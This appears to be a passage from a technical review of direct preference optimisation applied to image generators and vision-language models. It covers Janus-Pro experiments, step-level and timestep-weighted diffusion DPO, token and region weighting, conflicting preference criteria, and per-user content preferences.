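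Tang and colleagues also identify a mismatch that would remain even if the gap were zero. The ELBO describes a model that fills in masks at random. In use, LLaDA and similar models generate the answer in blocks and re-mask their lowest-confidence tokens, which changes how often each answer comes up. Image generators have a similar mismatch. Li and colleagues derive their loss for a path of 1,000 steps, but they generate their test images in 50 steps and with classifier-free guidance, neither of which the loss accounts for. This guidance is a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt.

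A text diffusion model thus faces the same obstacles as an image diffusion model: no exact likelihood, a bound that may loosen during training, and a sampler that differs from the model in the derivation. DPO's third assumption, a computable log-likelihood, fails for both because the output doesn't show which intermediate steps produced it. A model that generates an image one token at a time, in a fixed order, should therefore avoid the problem.

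## Image tokens with exact likelihoods: a test on models that read and draw

DPO's trouble with images could come from diffusion models' lack of an exact likelihood or from images themselves, perhaps because a single judgement of a whole picture gives too little information about its parts. Generators that produce a picture token by token have an exact likelihood, so they help to separate these explanations. If the missing likelihood is the cause, DPO should work about as well on image tokens as on text.

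DeepSeek's 2025 model Janus-Pro suits this test because it both answers questions about pictures and draws them. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer that uses vector quantisation (VQ) to turn a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into a 24-by-24 grid of tokens, each of them one of 16,384 entries in a fixed codebook. A picture is so represented as a sequence of 576 tokens, and its log-probability, like that of text, is an exact sum with one term per token. Janus-Pro uses a separate encoder, SigLIP, to read pictures, but the same language model for both tasks. Researchers can therefore apply the same loss to the same network twice, once with text as the output and once with an image.

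The likelihood is exact for the grid of tokens, rather than for the picture, so two grids that differ in a few tokens may look identical and still count as different outputs. Users also commonly sample from such models with classifier-free guidance, so the distribution they sample from still differs from the one in the loss.

### DPO on both abilities of Janus-Pro

In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (March 2026), Rao and Rachuri applied DPO to the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. They built preference pairs for understanding and for generation from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For understanding, the model answered questions about the photographs under two differently worded instructions, and the answer that mentioned more of the details in the human captions was preferred, which gave 1,300 pairs. For generation, the preferred output was the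 real photograph and the rejected one was Janus-Pro's own picture for the same caption. They kept the 288 pairs in which CLIP scored the photograph as the better match for the caption.

Rao and Rachuri compared seven training strategies with three random seeds each. Training ran for 1,000 steps, with one pair per step and beta set to 0.1. It changed only small LoRA add-ons to the language model and the layer that predicts image tokens. The understanding score runs from 0 to 6 and counts caption details in the model's answers. CLIPScore measures how well a generated picture matches its prompt. Table rows after the first show changes from the untrained model.

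| Training | Understanding, 7B | CLIPScore, 7B | Understanding, 1B | CLIPScore, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 26.87 | 2.57 | 25.10 |
| Understanding pairs only | +0.26 | −0.05 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
| Generation pairs only | +0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| Both, equal weights | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| Both, opposing gradient parts removed (PCGrad) | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.48 |
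| Both, weights from measured gradients | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.18 | −0.71 |
| Both, weights from output lengths | +0.04 | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.69 |
| Both, understanding weight fixed at 0.93 | +0.03 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.65 |

They also tried two ways to combine separately trained add-ons. Averaging the two sets improved neither understanding nor generation. Switching between them according to the task reproduces the two single-task results, so understanding rose by 0.26 and generation did not improve.

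The gain in understanding at 7B, 0.263 points with a p-value of 0.005, is the study's only significant improvement on that model, but it loses significance after correction for the 27 comparisons that Rao and Rachuri made. They attribute 42% of the gain to longer answers. They also judged the trained model with nearly the same score they had used to label its training pairs. On 500 questions from VQAv2, a standard test with short answers, accuracy rose only from 82.7% to 83.4%.

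None of the strategies changed CLIPScore significantly at 7B, and all of them lowered it at 1B. Generation-only training lowered it the most, so competition between the two tasks can't be the cause of the drop.

The training losses differ even more. Understanding-only training on the 7B model ended with a loss of 0.219, which for a single pair corresponds to an 80% implied probability of choosing the preferred answer. Generation-only training ended at 0.691. A 50% probability gives a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$, so the margin was about 0.004. With beta at 0.1, the two log-ratios differed by about 0.04 in total over 576 tokens.

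### Why equal weights favour the picture

Both tasks change the same add-ons, so they could interfere if their gradients point in opposite directions or if one gradient is much larger than the other. Rao and Rachuri checked for both problems in 200 pairs of gradients before any training.

The gradients for understanding and generation were almost perpendicular. Their average cosine was −0.0001 at 7B, where 1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite one. At 1B it was −0.003, a faint conflict. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so Rao and Rachuri also compared gradients from different preference pairs within the same task. Those cosines averaged 0.040 for understanding and 0.006 for generation, small but reliably above zero. Because the two tasks' gradients barely conflicted, PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes the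 other, changed them very little.

Gradients for image generation were about 14 times as large as those for text answers at 7B, and 11 times as large at 1B. Rao and Rachuri attribute this to length, since an image's log-probability sums 576 terms and an answer's only 30 to 100. With a typical answer of 65 tokens, the ratio of lengths is about 9, and they suggest that larger gradients per image token account for the rest. But the total gradient grows in proportion to the number of tokens only if each token's contribution points in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, nine times as many tokens would give a gradient only about three times as large, so length may explain less of the difference than they think.

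The length-based remedy gives each task a weight proportional to the length of the other task's output. For $N$ image tokens and $T$ text tokens, the weight on understanding is

$$w_U = \frac{N}{N+T} = \frac{576}{576+50} = 0.92,$$

which leaves 0.08 for generation. Answers of 30 tokens would give 0.95 and answers of 100 tokens 0.85. Weights computed from the gradients themselves settled at about 0.93 during training, close to the length-based value.

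Suppose the understanding gradient has length 1 and the generation gradient, at right angles to it, has length 14. The last column shows how far a combined step of length 1 moves along the understanding gradient.

| Weight on understanding | Understanding gradient after weighting | Generation gradient after weighting | Progress on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
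| 0.933 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Rao and Rachuri clip any gradient longer than 1 and use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step. When the generation gradient is large, both methods shrink the rest of the update, including the small part that would have improved understanding. In plain gradient descent, a large gradient perpendicular to the understanding gradient would not change progress on understanding.

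Correcting the weights did not restore most of the gain, so the imbalance explains only part of what was lost in joint training. At 7B, none of the resulting gains in understanding was significant, and the largest was 0.04, compared with 0.26 when understanding was trained alone. The combined loss with length-based weights ended at 0.579. If the generation part stayed at 0.693, the understanding part was still about 0.57, far above the 0.219 reached in separate training. At 1B, where the imbalance was almost as large, equal weights already gave a gain of 0.15, and rebalancing added only 0.01 to 0.03.

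### Are image tokens the bottleneck?

Rao and Rachuri attribute the failure of generation to discrete image tokens. They argue that image quality depends on all 576 tokens together, while the log-probability is a sum of one term per token, and each term carries little information about the whole image. They take the loss near $\ln 2$ as evidence that the model gives preferred and rejected sequences nearly equal probabilities.

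The flat loss shows that training barely moved the model, not that the model couldn't tell the pictures apart. Every DPO run starts at $\ln 2$, whatever the data. A model could assign one picture a million times the probability of the other and still have a loss of $\ln 2$, provided the reference model did too. The large gradients suggest that the model could tell the pictures apart, since two indistinguishable sequences would have nearly equal gradients, which would mostly cancel when DPO subtracts one from the other.

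Splitting the log-probability into terms is not an obstacle in principle either. Each term depends on all the earlier tokens, so together the terms can represent any preference about whole pictures. The same applies to text, where the quality of an argument is also a property of the whole.

Other features of the experiment might explain the result:

- **Real photographs as preferred outputs.** Janus-Pro would hardly ever produce them, which strains the assumption that the reference model could have produced the pair. Rao and Rachuri checked this with 153 pairs in which Janus-Pro had made both pictures. CLIPScore again fell slightly, by 0.16, so the photographs are probably not the main cause.
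- **Few pairs.** The experiments used 150 to 288 pairs, too narrow a range to show what thousands would do. Rao and Rachuri reply that more data can't help if each pair supplies a negligible signal, but this conflicts with their own measurement of large gradients. What the gradients lacked was agreement from one pair to the next, and more pairs could help with that.
- **A low learning rate.** The rate was $10^{-6}$. It was high enough for understanding, where the trained model moved 960 times as far from the reference per token. But gradients that agree less with one another need more or larger steps to add up to anything.
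- **CLIPScore.** With 200 pictures per seed, the 95% interval for generation-only training at 7B runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.5, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, consider CLIP-based scores increasingly inadequate for modern generators. A better measure would not explain the flat training loss, though.

The strongest evidence against the bottleneck is that DPO has worked on Janus-Pro's image tokens. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, had the model draw four pictures for each of 5,600 prompts, scored them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The prompts came from T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures combine colours, shapes, textures and positions as described. The average score rose from 38.6 to at least 53.9 with every reward model. The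 highest score, 57.8, came from labels made with the benchmark's own scoring tools, but even the lowest, 53.9, came from HPS, a general preference model.

This gain depended partly on the kind of prompt. On GenEval, whose prompts are short and formulaic, scores stayed between 77.3 and 80.0, compared with 78.0 before training. The 15-point gain on the first benchmark still shows that the method can extract a signal from image tokens. Tripling the number of prompts added only 0.4 points, so a few thousand pairs may be enough.

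The setup matters a lot, and DPO was less successful in *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used Janus-Pro-7B to judge its own pictures and trained it on the results with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. DPO with a small supervised term raised the T2I-CompBench++ score from 35.2 to only 35.4. Supervised training on the preferred pictures alone, at the same learning rate, raised it to 43.3, so the small gain was due to this version of DPO and not to any difficulty in training image tokens.

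Online reinforcement learning has also improved the 1-billion-parameter model, whose pictures got worse in all of Rao and Rachuri's runs. In *STAGE* (2025), plain GRPO, which scores a group of fresh samples against one another, lowered the model's GenEval score from 0.64 to 0.57, but a stabilised version raised it to 0.80.

Discrete tokens may still limit how much training can achieve. DPO on the language model changes which tokens it chooses but not the decoder that turns them into pixels. *RankE* (2026) identifies this fixed decoder as a major bottleneck once preference optimisation has changed the tokens. The worry about whole-picture judgements also has some merit. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in a picture the same credit, and instead uses the guidance signal to concentrate learning on important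 regions. Giving every token the same credit makes training less efficient, but it doesn't mean that DPO can't work.

The exact-likelihood test therefore doesn't show that DPO inherently fails on images, or that the missing likelihood was the main problem, since Diffusion-DPO also improves generators without an exact likelihood. The March 2026 failure most likely came from too little training on too few pairs. Tong and colleagues' success can't confirm this because they changed so much else, including the prompts and the labels. Running their 5,600 pairs through Rao and Rachuri's setup, and then raising the learning rate, would settle much of the question.

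### Earlier attempts to train both abilities

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to understanding and generation together in *HermesFlow*, 13 months before Rao and Rachuri, who describe their own work as the first to do so. *HermesFlow* used Show-o, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that fills in masked image tokens over several steps, as LLaDA does with text. Show-o's image likelihoods are therefore not exact, so *HermesFlow* can't replace the test on Janus-Pro.

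The method starts from 5,000 pictures with captions. Show-o writes several captions for each picture, and the ones most and least similar to the original caption form the understanding pair. It also draws several pictures for each caption and answers questions about them. The pictures with the most and fewest correct answers form the generation pair. Pair-DPO then trains on both pairs at once. With $\Delta_U$ and $\Delta_G$ for the two margins, its published loss is

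$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_U\, \Delta_G).$$

Yang and colleagues derive this from the sum of two ordinary DPO losses, $-\log\sigma(\Delta_U) - \log\sigma(\Delta_G)$, but the step from the sum to the product is invalid. If both margins are −2, so that the model has moved the wrong way on both tasks, their product is 4 and the loss is only 0.02, whereas the sum of the two losses would be 4.25. Training on the product also can't start, because both margins are zero at first and the gradient with respect to each is proportional to the other. Show-o did change during training, so the code presumably used the sum or something like it.

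The reported results are good, especially for generation. POPE tests for hallucinated objects, and DPG-Bench tests long prompts.

| Training | POPE | MMMU | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 27.4 | 0.53 | 67.48 |
| DPO, understanding pairs | 80.8 | 27.8 | 0.58 | 67.88 |
| DPO, generation pairs | 80.5 | 27.5 | 0.70 | 70.03 |
| Pair-DPO, one round | 81.1 | 28.0 | 0.68 | 70.19 |
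| Pair-DPO, three rounds | 81.4 | 28.3 | 0.69 | 70.22 |

Training on generation pairs alone produced nearly all of the improvement in generation, so the joint loss added little there. The joint loss also did not improve one ability at the expense of the other, whereas in Janus-Pro at 7B, joint training erased the gain in understanding.

A later comparison casts doubt on the size of the improvement. When Han and colleagues tested both models themselves, HermesFlow scored 0.68 on GenEval, close to its published figure, but the base Show-o model scored 0.70 instead of the published 0.53. On T2I-CompBench++ the two scored almost the same, at 49.65 and 49.66. Yang and colleagues had copied at least some of their baseline figures from the original Show-o paper, so much of the apparent gain may come from a difference in the version or settings of Show-o.

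Nine months before Rao and Rachuri, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, trained Janus-Pro-7B itself in both understanding and generating images. The model scored its own outputs by running the task backwards. It scored a description by the likelihood of the original picture given that description, and a picture by the likelihood of the original prompt given that picture. Training used the best and worst of eight fresh samples. Hong and colleagues report average gains of 11.7% on T2I-CompBench and 5% on GenEval, and a gain of 7.5% on LLaVA-Bench, a test of answers about pictures.

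Hong and colleagues used the SimPO loss, which divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, so a 576-token picture doesn't outweigh a short answer just because its sum has more terms. They didn't test this length normalisation separately, so the fresh samples may account for more of the improvement.

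## What one label on a whole output can teach

A DPO label compares two complete outputs, whether each is a five-word answer or a picture that took 50 denoising steps to make. Summing up an output's quality in one number therefore assumes that the model can learn which parts of the output led to the label, and that people rank outputs on a single scale.

Text has the problem of parts too. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the implicit reward of an answer as a sum over its tokens:

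$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

For an ideally trained model, each term is the token's advantage, roughly how much better that token is than the model's usual choice at that point. DPO can therefore represent a separate reward for every token, but the label constrains only the sum. Each training step pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred answer, including the mistakes, with the same weight, and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected answer.

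For text, two things make it easier to learn which parts of an answer led to its label. Tokens before the first difference between the two answers are identical and have the same context, so their terms cancel exactly. Over many pairs, words that are equally common in preferred and rejected answers get pushed both ways, while words that appear more often with one label get pushed mostly in one direction. This averaging eventually isolates the parts responsible, but it needs a lot of data because each comparison carries at most one bit of information.

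This helps less with images, because two images generated from different noise have no shared beginning that could cancel out. Diffusion-DPO also applies the label separately at each timestep, so timesteps can't fully compensate for one another as tokens can.

### Why a noisy image may deserve a different label

Suppose the prompt asks for two dogs on a beach. Image A has well-rendered fur but shows three dogs, while image B shows two dogs with smeared paws. A viewer picks A for the fur. Adding heavy noise to both images hides the fur and the paws, leaving three blobs in A and two in B. B is better judged on the blobs alone, but Diffusion-DPO still trains the model to prefer A's layout.

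*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that such cases are common in Pick-a-Pic, a large public collection of human choices between generated images. An automatic predictor of aesthetic quality scores nearly half of the winning images lower than the losing ones. About 40% of the winners have a lower CLIP score, and over 70% score lower on at least one of the two measures.

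The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because the statistics may reflect poor scores as much as conflicting criteria. A score unrelated to people's choices would disagree with them half the time, so the aesthetic predictor does barely better than chance. If the two scores erred independently at these rates, about 69% of winners would lose on at least one of them.

### Judging every step

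Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), which a team led by Zhanhao Liang introduced in 2024, gives each step its own label. It works like this:

1. Let the model denoise a picture part of the way, to $x_{t+1}$.
2. Draw several candidates for the next, slightly cleaner version $x_t$ from that same picture.
3. Score the candidates with a reward model and take the best and the worst as a pair.
4. Apply DPO to this one step.

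The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t^w \mid x_{t+1},c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w \mid x_{t+1},c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t^l \mid x_{t+1},c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l \mid x_{t+1},c)}\right).$$

This improves the loss as well as the labels. The probability of a single denoising step can be computed exactly, so the loss needs no evidence lower bound. Both candidates also start from the same noisy image and prompt, so the partition function cancels. However, SPO needs a reward model and has to generate images during training, and DPO was attractive partly because it required neither.

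SPO's weak point is its reward model, a modified CLIP-style model that scores ordinary images. SPO therefore has to estimate the finished image from the noisy one and decode it into pixels before scoring it. At high noise this estimate is blurry, so SPO trains only on timesteps up to 750 out of 1,000. This skips the noisiest quarter, in which the generator determines the image's layout.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* proposes latent preference optimisation (LPO), which keeps SPO's loss but replaces the reward model with one built from a diffusion model. A diffusion model can already process noisy encodings, so its internal features can be used to compute a preference score at any noise level. The researchers trained this reward model on Pick-a-Pic images with added noise.

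That training gives noisy images the labels of the finished ones, which relies on the assumption LPO was meant to avoid. To reduce the resulting errors, the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner also scored at least as well as the loser on two measures of prompt match and not much worse on aesthetics, which left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs.

The table gives their results. PickScore is an automatic prediction of human preference. Training time includes the reward model.

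| Model and training | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval | Hours on an A100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, none | 20.56 | 5.47 | 42.6 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 5.60 | 43.8 | 240 |
| SPO | 21.22 | 5.93 | 40.5 | 80 |
| LPO | 21.69 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 23 |
| SDXL, none | 21.65 | 5.92 | 49.4 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.22 | 5.94 | 57.8 | 2,560 |
| SPO | 22.70 | 6.34 | 50.5 | 234 |
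| LPO | 22.86 | 6.36 | 59.3 | 92 |

SPO made the pictures prettier but barely improved the objects in them, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it made the objects worse. The skipped timesteps partly explain this. LPO scored 48.3 on GenEval when restricted to timesteps 750 to 950, almost as much as with the full range. It scored 44.9 with timesteps 0 to 700, and 40.1 with only the least noisy steps, 0 to 200, which is below the untrained model.

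Wrong labels on noisy images seem to matter, though less than the motivation for these methods suggests. Without the filter, LPO still raised PickScore from 20.56 to 21.49, more than four fifths of its full gain. On GenEval it reached 45.7, about half of the full gain. Much of the gain that remains without the filter presumably comes from comparing fresh candidates that share a starting point.

### Changing how much each timestep counts

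A simpler remedy keeps the existing labels and changes the weight of each timestep. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, measured the implicit reward in ten ranges of timesteps, with 500 pairs in each, and found it much smaller at high noise. Layout is largely set at those timesteps, so a preference about it hardly affects the loss. They sample the noisy timesteps more often and multiply the implicit reward there by a larger factor. They limit how much this factor differs between timesteps because it also controls how far the model can drift.

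The resulting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the original in 78.8% of image comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores, compared with 69.4% for plain Diffusion-DPO. The gain was only about one point for two other preference losses. All these results also involve periodic updates of the reference model, so they don't isolate the effect of the timesteps.

In *Timestep Weighting*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a reason for the imbalance. A flow-matching model can predict the noise, the clean image or the velocity between them, and any one prediction implies the other two. The size of the error depends on which of the three the loss uses. With time running from 0 for noise to 1 for the image, a velocity error of $e$ corresponds to a noise error of $t^2 e$ and an image error of $(1-t)^2 e$. At $t = 0.1$, where the picture is almost all noise, these are $0.01e$ and $0.81e$. A similar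 conversion holds for older diffusion models, which measure errors in the noise, so Diffusion-DPO on such a model unintentionally gives little weight to the noisiest steps.

No fixed correction is likely to suit every preference. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a small image generator with six rewards. Rewards for showing a car worked best with strong emphasis on high noise, and a reward for the pattern of edges worked best with less emphasis there. On three of the rewards, emphasising high noise first and then shifting towards low noise beat every fixed weighting they tried. They used online reinforcement learning on tiny images, so the best weights for DPO may differ, but it makes sense that those would also depend on what the reward measures.

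### Which part of the picture

Even at the right timestep, the reason for a choice may occupy a small part of the image. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from September, uses the example of a robot that should have the number 42 on its chest. One image may win because the number is legible, while the two images also differ in pose, lighting and background. Token-oriented preference optimisation (ToPO) tries to find the relevant region without extra labels or a reward model:

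1. Add the same noise to both images at four noise levels and let the frozen reference model denoise them.
2. At every location, take the absolute difference between its errors on the two images. Averaging over noise levels gives a map of locations, and averaging over locations gives a weight for each noise level.
3. Use the model's cross-attention, which links words of the prompt to regions of the preferred image, to find the words whose regions contain most of the difference. Raise the weight of those regions.
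4. Multiply the denoising errors in the Diffusion-DPO loss by the map, and the margin by the timestep's weight.

The label still determines which image to favour, while the map only sets how much each region counts in the update. Half of each weight comes from a fixed default so that no region drops out entirely.

But a large difference in error need not be the reason for the choice. If one image has a crowd where the other has clear sky, the errors will differ greatly there, whatever the viewer cared about. The third step narrows these differences to things the prompt mentions, but if the viewer chose an image for a sunset that the prompt didn't mention, that preference then has little influence. ToPO therefore partly identifies what the prompt asked for instead of why the viewer chose the image.

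In a blind study of SDXL images with 16 participants and 300 prompts, participants preferred ToPO to Diffusion-DPO 63.3% of the time overall and 65.3% of the time for faithfulness to the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO's average GenEval score was 0.509, against 0.459 for Diffusion-DPO. More than half of that lead came before ToPO training, because Xu and colleagues started from a model that had supervised training on winning images and already scored 0.488. In a comparison with three seeds and matched starting points, ToPO still scored higher on all the preference measures for this model.

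The most informative control shuffles the weights, so that they have the same sizes but land in random places.

| Weights in ToPO | PickScore | GenEval average |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 21.24 | 0.471 |
| Shuffled | 21.38 | 0.493 |
| As computed | 21.54 | 0.509 |

Shuffled weights kept about half of the benefit on both measures, so something about unequal weights helps even when they are placed at random. Only the other half of the benefit is evidence that ToPO finds the right places, and that evidence is tentative because each row comes from a single run.

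### Which words in an answer

For vision-language models, annotators can mark the error directly. In RLHF-V, a method from 2023, they correct the hallucinated segments of an answer and leave the rest alone. The corrected answer becomes the preferred output and the original the rejected one, so the changed words show the reason for the label. The loss then gives the corrected segments more weight. If an annotator changes three tokens in a 60-token answer, those three are 5% of the terms in ordinary DPO. If each counts five times, they make up 21% of the total weight.

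RLHF-V's corrections mark exactly which words to change, but the reason for each change is in the image. The model can still learn to prefer the corrected answer without using the image, because the wording of the pairs usually gives that answer away, as the text-only reward models showed.

Later methods use the image and need no annotator. V-DPO and TPO (token preference optimisation) estimate how much the prediction of each token depends on the image, and give more weight to the tokens that depend on it more. In "two dogs are playing on a beach", the tokens for "two" and "beach" should then count for more than "are" and "on".

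Zhang and colleagues object that these weights come from the model being trained, whose visual perception still needs improving. They give the example of a photograph with men and ships. The model's prediction of "men" depends strongly on the image and its prediction of "ships" hardly does, so weighting by dependence gives more training to the word the model already grounds well. The criticism is sound, since a token can have low dependence either because it needs no image or because the model has failed to use the image.

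Their method, UE-DPO, tries to separate the two. It blurs the image and records the token the model then predicts. It then restores the clear image and checks whether the model still scores that prediction above the token in the answer. If so, and if the answer's token depends little on the image, UE-DPO gives the answer's token up to 30% more weight in the preferred answer. In the rejected answer, it reduces the penalty on some tokens that depend on the image, since a rejected answer can contain correct observations.

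The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. RLHF-V supplies 5,700 pairs based on human feedback, and RLAIF-V supplies 16,000 based on feedback from AI models.

| Training | Data | MMHalBench score | AMBER, faulty responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.01 | 34.7 |
| DPO | RLHF-V | 2.26 | 22.9 |
| V-DPO | RLHF-V | 2.16 | 27.3 |
| TPO | RLHF-V | 2.47 | – |
| UE-DPO | RLHF-V | 2.82 | 17.4 |
| DPO | RLAIF-V | 2.73 | 13.4 |
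| UE-DPO | RLAIF-V | 2.95 | 12.5 |

V-DPO did no better than plain DPO here, although differences in training setup may account for that. UE-DPO clearly helped on the smaller dataset, with most of the gain coming from the preferred answers. On the larger dataset, its advantage on AMBER shrank to less than a point, as we would expect if averaging over more pairs has the same effect as weighting tokens.

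UE-DPO also risks encouraging hallucinations. One of the words it singled out referred to people in the far background of a photograph, who were there but probably too small for the model to see. Extra training on that word can teach the model to mention people it can't make out.

### When the criteria disagree

Finding the right part of the output doesn't help if the label mixes several standards. For example, slightly different versions of the two earlier dog pictures could be scored separately for looks and for faithfulness to the prompt.

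| | Looks | Faithfulness | Total, equal weights | Total, faithfulness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, golden sunset, three dogs | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Image B, flat light, two dogs | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Chance that a viewer prefers A | | | 62% | 27% |

Someone who wants a poster might weight the two criteria equally, while someone illustrating a counting book might give faithfulness double weight. If half the labels come from each kind of viewer, A wins 45% of the time. DPO would then train the model to treat the two images as about equally good, even though they differ clearly on both criteria.

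Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, describe a second problem. Whenever A wins, DPO trains the model towards everything in it, including the extra dog. They present this as a basic flaw in the Bradley-Terry model, but that model needs only one score per output, and a weighted sum of criteria provides one. If every viewer used the same weights, the label would correctly show which output had the higher total, and people would want to lose some faithfulness for a better sunset. Bradley-Terry fails when the weights vary between viewers or prompts.

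Conflicts are frequent in the data. In *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored the image pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 with five automatic measures, and all five favoured the same image in only 20.79% of pairs. Five coin tosses would all agree 6.25% of the time, so the measures seem to be related, but only weakly.

Their loss, Poly-DPO, adds one term. With $p$ for the probability that the model assigns to the labelled choice, it is

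$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p + \alpha(1-p),$$

and the weight of a pair in the gradient changes from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$. They found $\alpha = 8$ best for Pick-a-Pic v2.

| Probability of the labelled choice | Weight in DPO | Weight in Poly-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Pairs that the model ranks badly dominate DPO's gradient. These are the pairs it has yet to learn if the labels are clean, but when labels are noisy, many of them have a label that contradicts the rest of the data. Poly-DPO instead gives the most weight to pairs where the model has no clear preference between the two outputs. It also reduces the weight of correctly ranked pairs more slowly than DPO does, so part of its effect may come from further widening the margin between the outputs in each pair.

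On GenEval, Poly-DPO scored 49.87 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a gain of 6.87 over Diffusion-DPO, and 60.34 with SDXL, a gain of 2.32. Diffusion-DPO had raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score only from 42.34 to 43.00. Poly-DPO improved that model most on counting (38.75 to 51.25), colours, and attaching attributes to the right object (3.75 to 14.00), but counting got slightly worse on SDXL. Poly-DPO also scored a little above the published figures for LPO on both models, with no reward model and no new images, so handling noisy labels better can evidently help as much as labelling every step.

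Better labels make the extra term unnecessary. For the ViPO dataset, Li and colleagues generated a million image pairs in five categories, including aesthetics, faithfulness to the prompt and text rendering, and had vision-language models label them. On a sample, these labels matched the majority of human raters 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for an average individual rater. When they trained on this dataset, the best $\alpha$ was close to zero, where Poly-DPO is nearly identical to Diffusion-DPO. For a deliberately easy dataset, with rejected images taken from other prompts, the best $\alpha$ was negative. DPO's loss therefore works well on clean comparisons, and much of its trouble on Pick-a-Pic comes from the labels.

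### Telling the model which criterion won

Jang and colleagues keep the conflicting pairs. Their method, MCDPO, adds a list to the prompt that records whether the first image wins, loses or ties on each of five criteria: the human's choice, aesthetics, CLIP score (which measures faithfulness to the prompt), and two automatic predictors of preference, HPSv2 and PickScore. For the dog pictures, the list might record a win on aesthetics and a loss on CLIP score, and the model learns to favour A. The same pair also appears with the list reversed, and the model learns to favour B. Each time, both images share the same prompt and list, so the partition function still cancels. To generate an image, the user requests a win on all five criteria.

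They compared several ways of using the same amount of data on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The figures are average win rates against the untrained model. They also used four of their six automatic judges to build the lists, so the table shows those four separately from the other two, ImageReward and MPS.

| Training | Win rate, four scores used in the lists (%) | Win rate, two other scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
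| DPO, random pairs | 67 | 65 |
| DPO, only pairs without conflict | 79 | 78 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 82 | 80 |
| DPO, only conflicting pairs | 59 | 59 |
| MCDPO, only conflicting pairs | 78 | 74 |

It is impressive that MCDPO succeeds when trained only on conflicting pairs, because no example in that training set wins on every criterion. In practice, though, ordinary DPO gets nearly all of the same benefit if the conflicting pairs are left out of its training data. MCDPO also needs extra network layers and a round of supervised training first. Its images matched their prompts slightly less well than ordinary DPO's, with a CLIP-score win rate of 57.6% against 60.4%.

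The rule for leaving pairs out determines whose priorities the model learns, even when all the remaining pairs reflect real human choices. When the LPO researchers required winners to be at least as good as losers on aesthetics, as well as on everything else, the final images had an aesthetic score of 6.39 and a GenEval score of 45.8. With the most lenient rule for aesthetics, the scores were 5.75 and 48.6.

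### When the people disagree

Some content has no single correct label, however well the data is cleaned. A medical teacher may want an anatomical picture that a parent wants to block. To study such differences with Diffusion-DPO, Lei and colleagues built Sage, a dataset with 44,100 preference pairs and 1,000 simulated users. Each pair has one picture made from a risky prompt and one made from a harmless rewording of it. The harmless picture is preferred if the user's profile bans the category, such as violence, and the risky one is preferred if the profile allows it. They applied this to seven categories and left out three, including illegal content, for which they want the same rule for everyone.

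The same two pictures can have opposite labels for different users. Without information about the user, these labels would cancel out, and the model could learn only an average tolerance that suits few people. Lei and colleagues therefore add a representation of the user to the model's input through a small adapter. The labels then no longer contradict each other, because each applies to a particular user, just as "two dogs" can be the preferred answer for one photograph and the rejected answer for another.

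Their version of SDXL stayed within the user's limits in 68.4% of cases, and in 65.2% for users who were not in the training data. The best alternative, an existing safety-trained model with prompts rewritten to suit each user, scored 57.2% and 54.4%. In a smaller experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model did best when given both the user's attributes, such as age, religion and health, and the lists of banned and allowed categories. It passed 64.3% of the time with both, 51.2% with only the lists, and 38.4% with only the attributes.

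The adaptation is asymmetrical. Before this training, an automatic classifier flagged 58% of SDXL's pictures on Sage prompts as inappropriate. After it, the rate fell to 9.6% with the strictest of five test profiles and to 39% even with the most permissive. Some of the training apparently makes the model more cautious for everyone.

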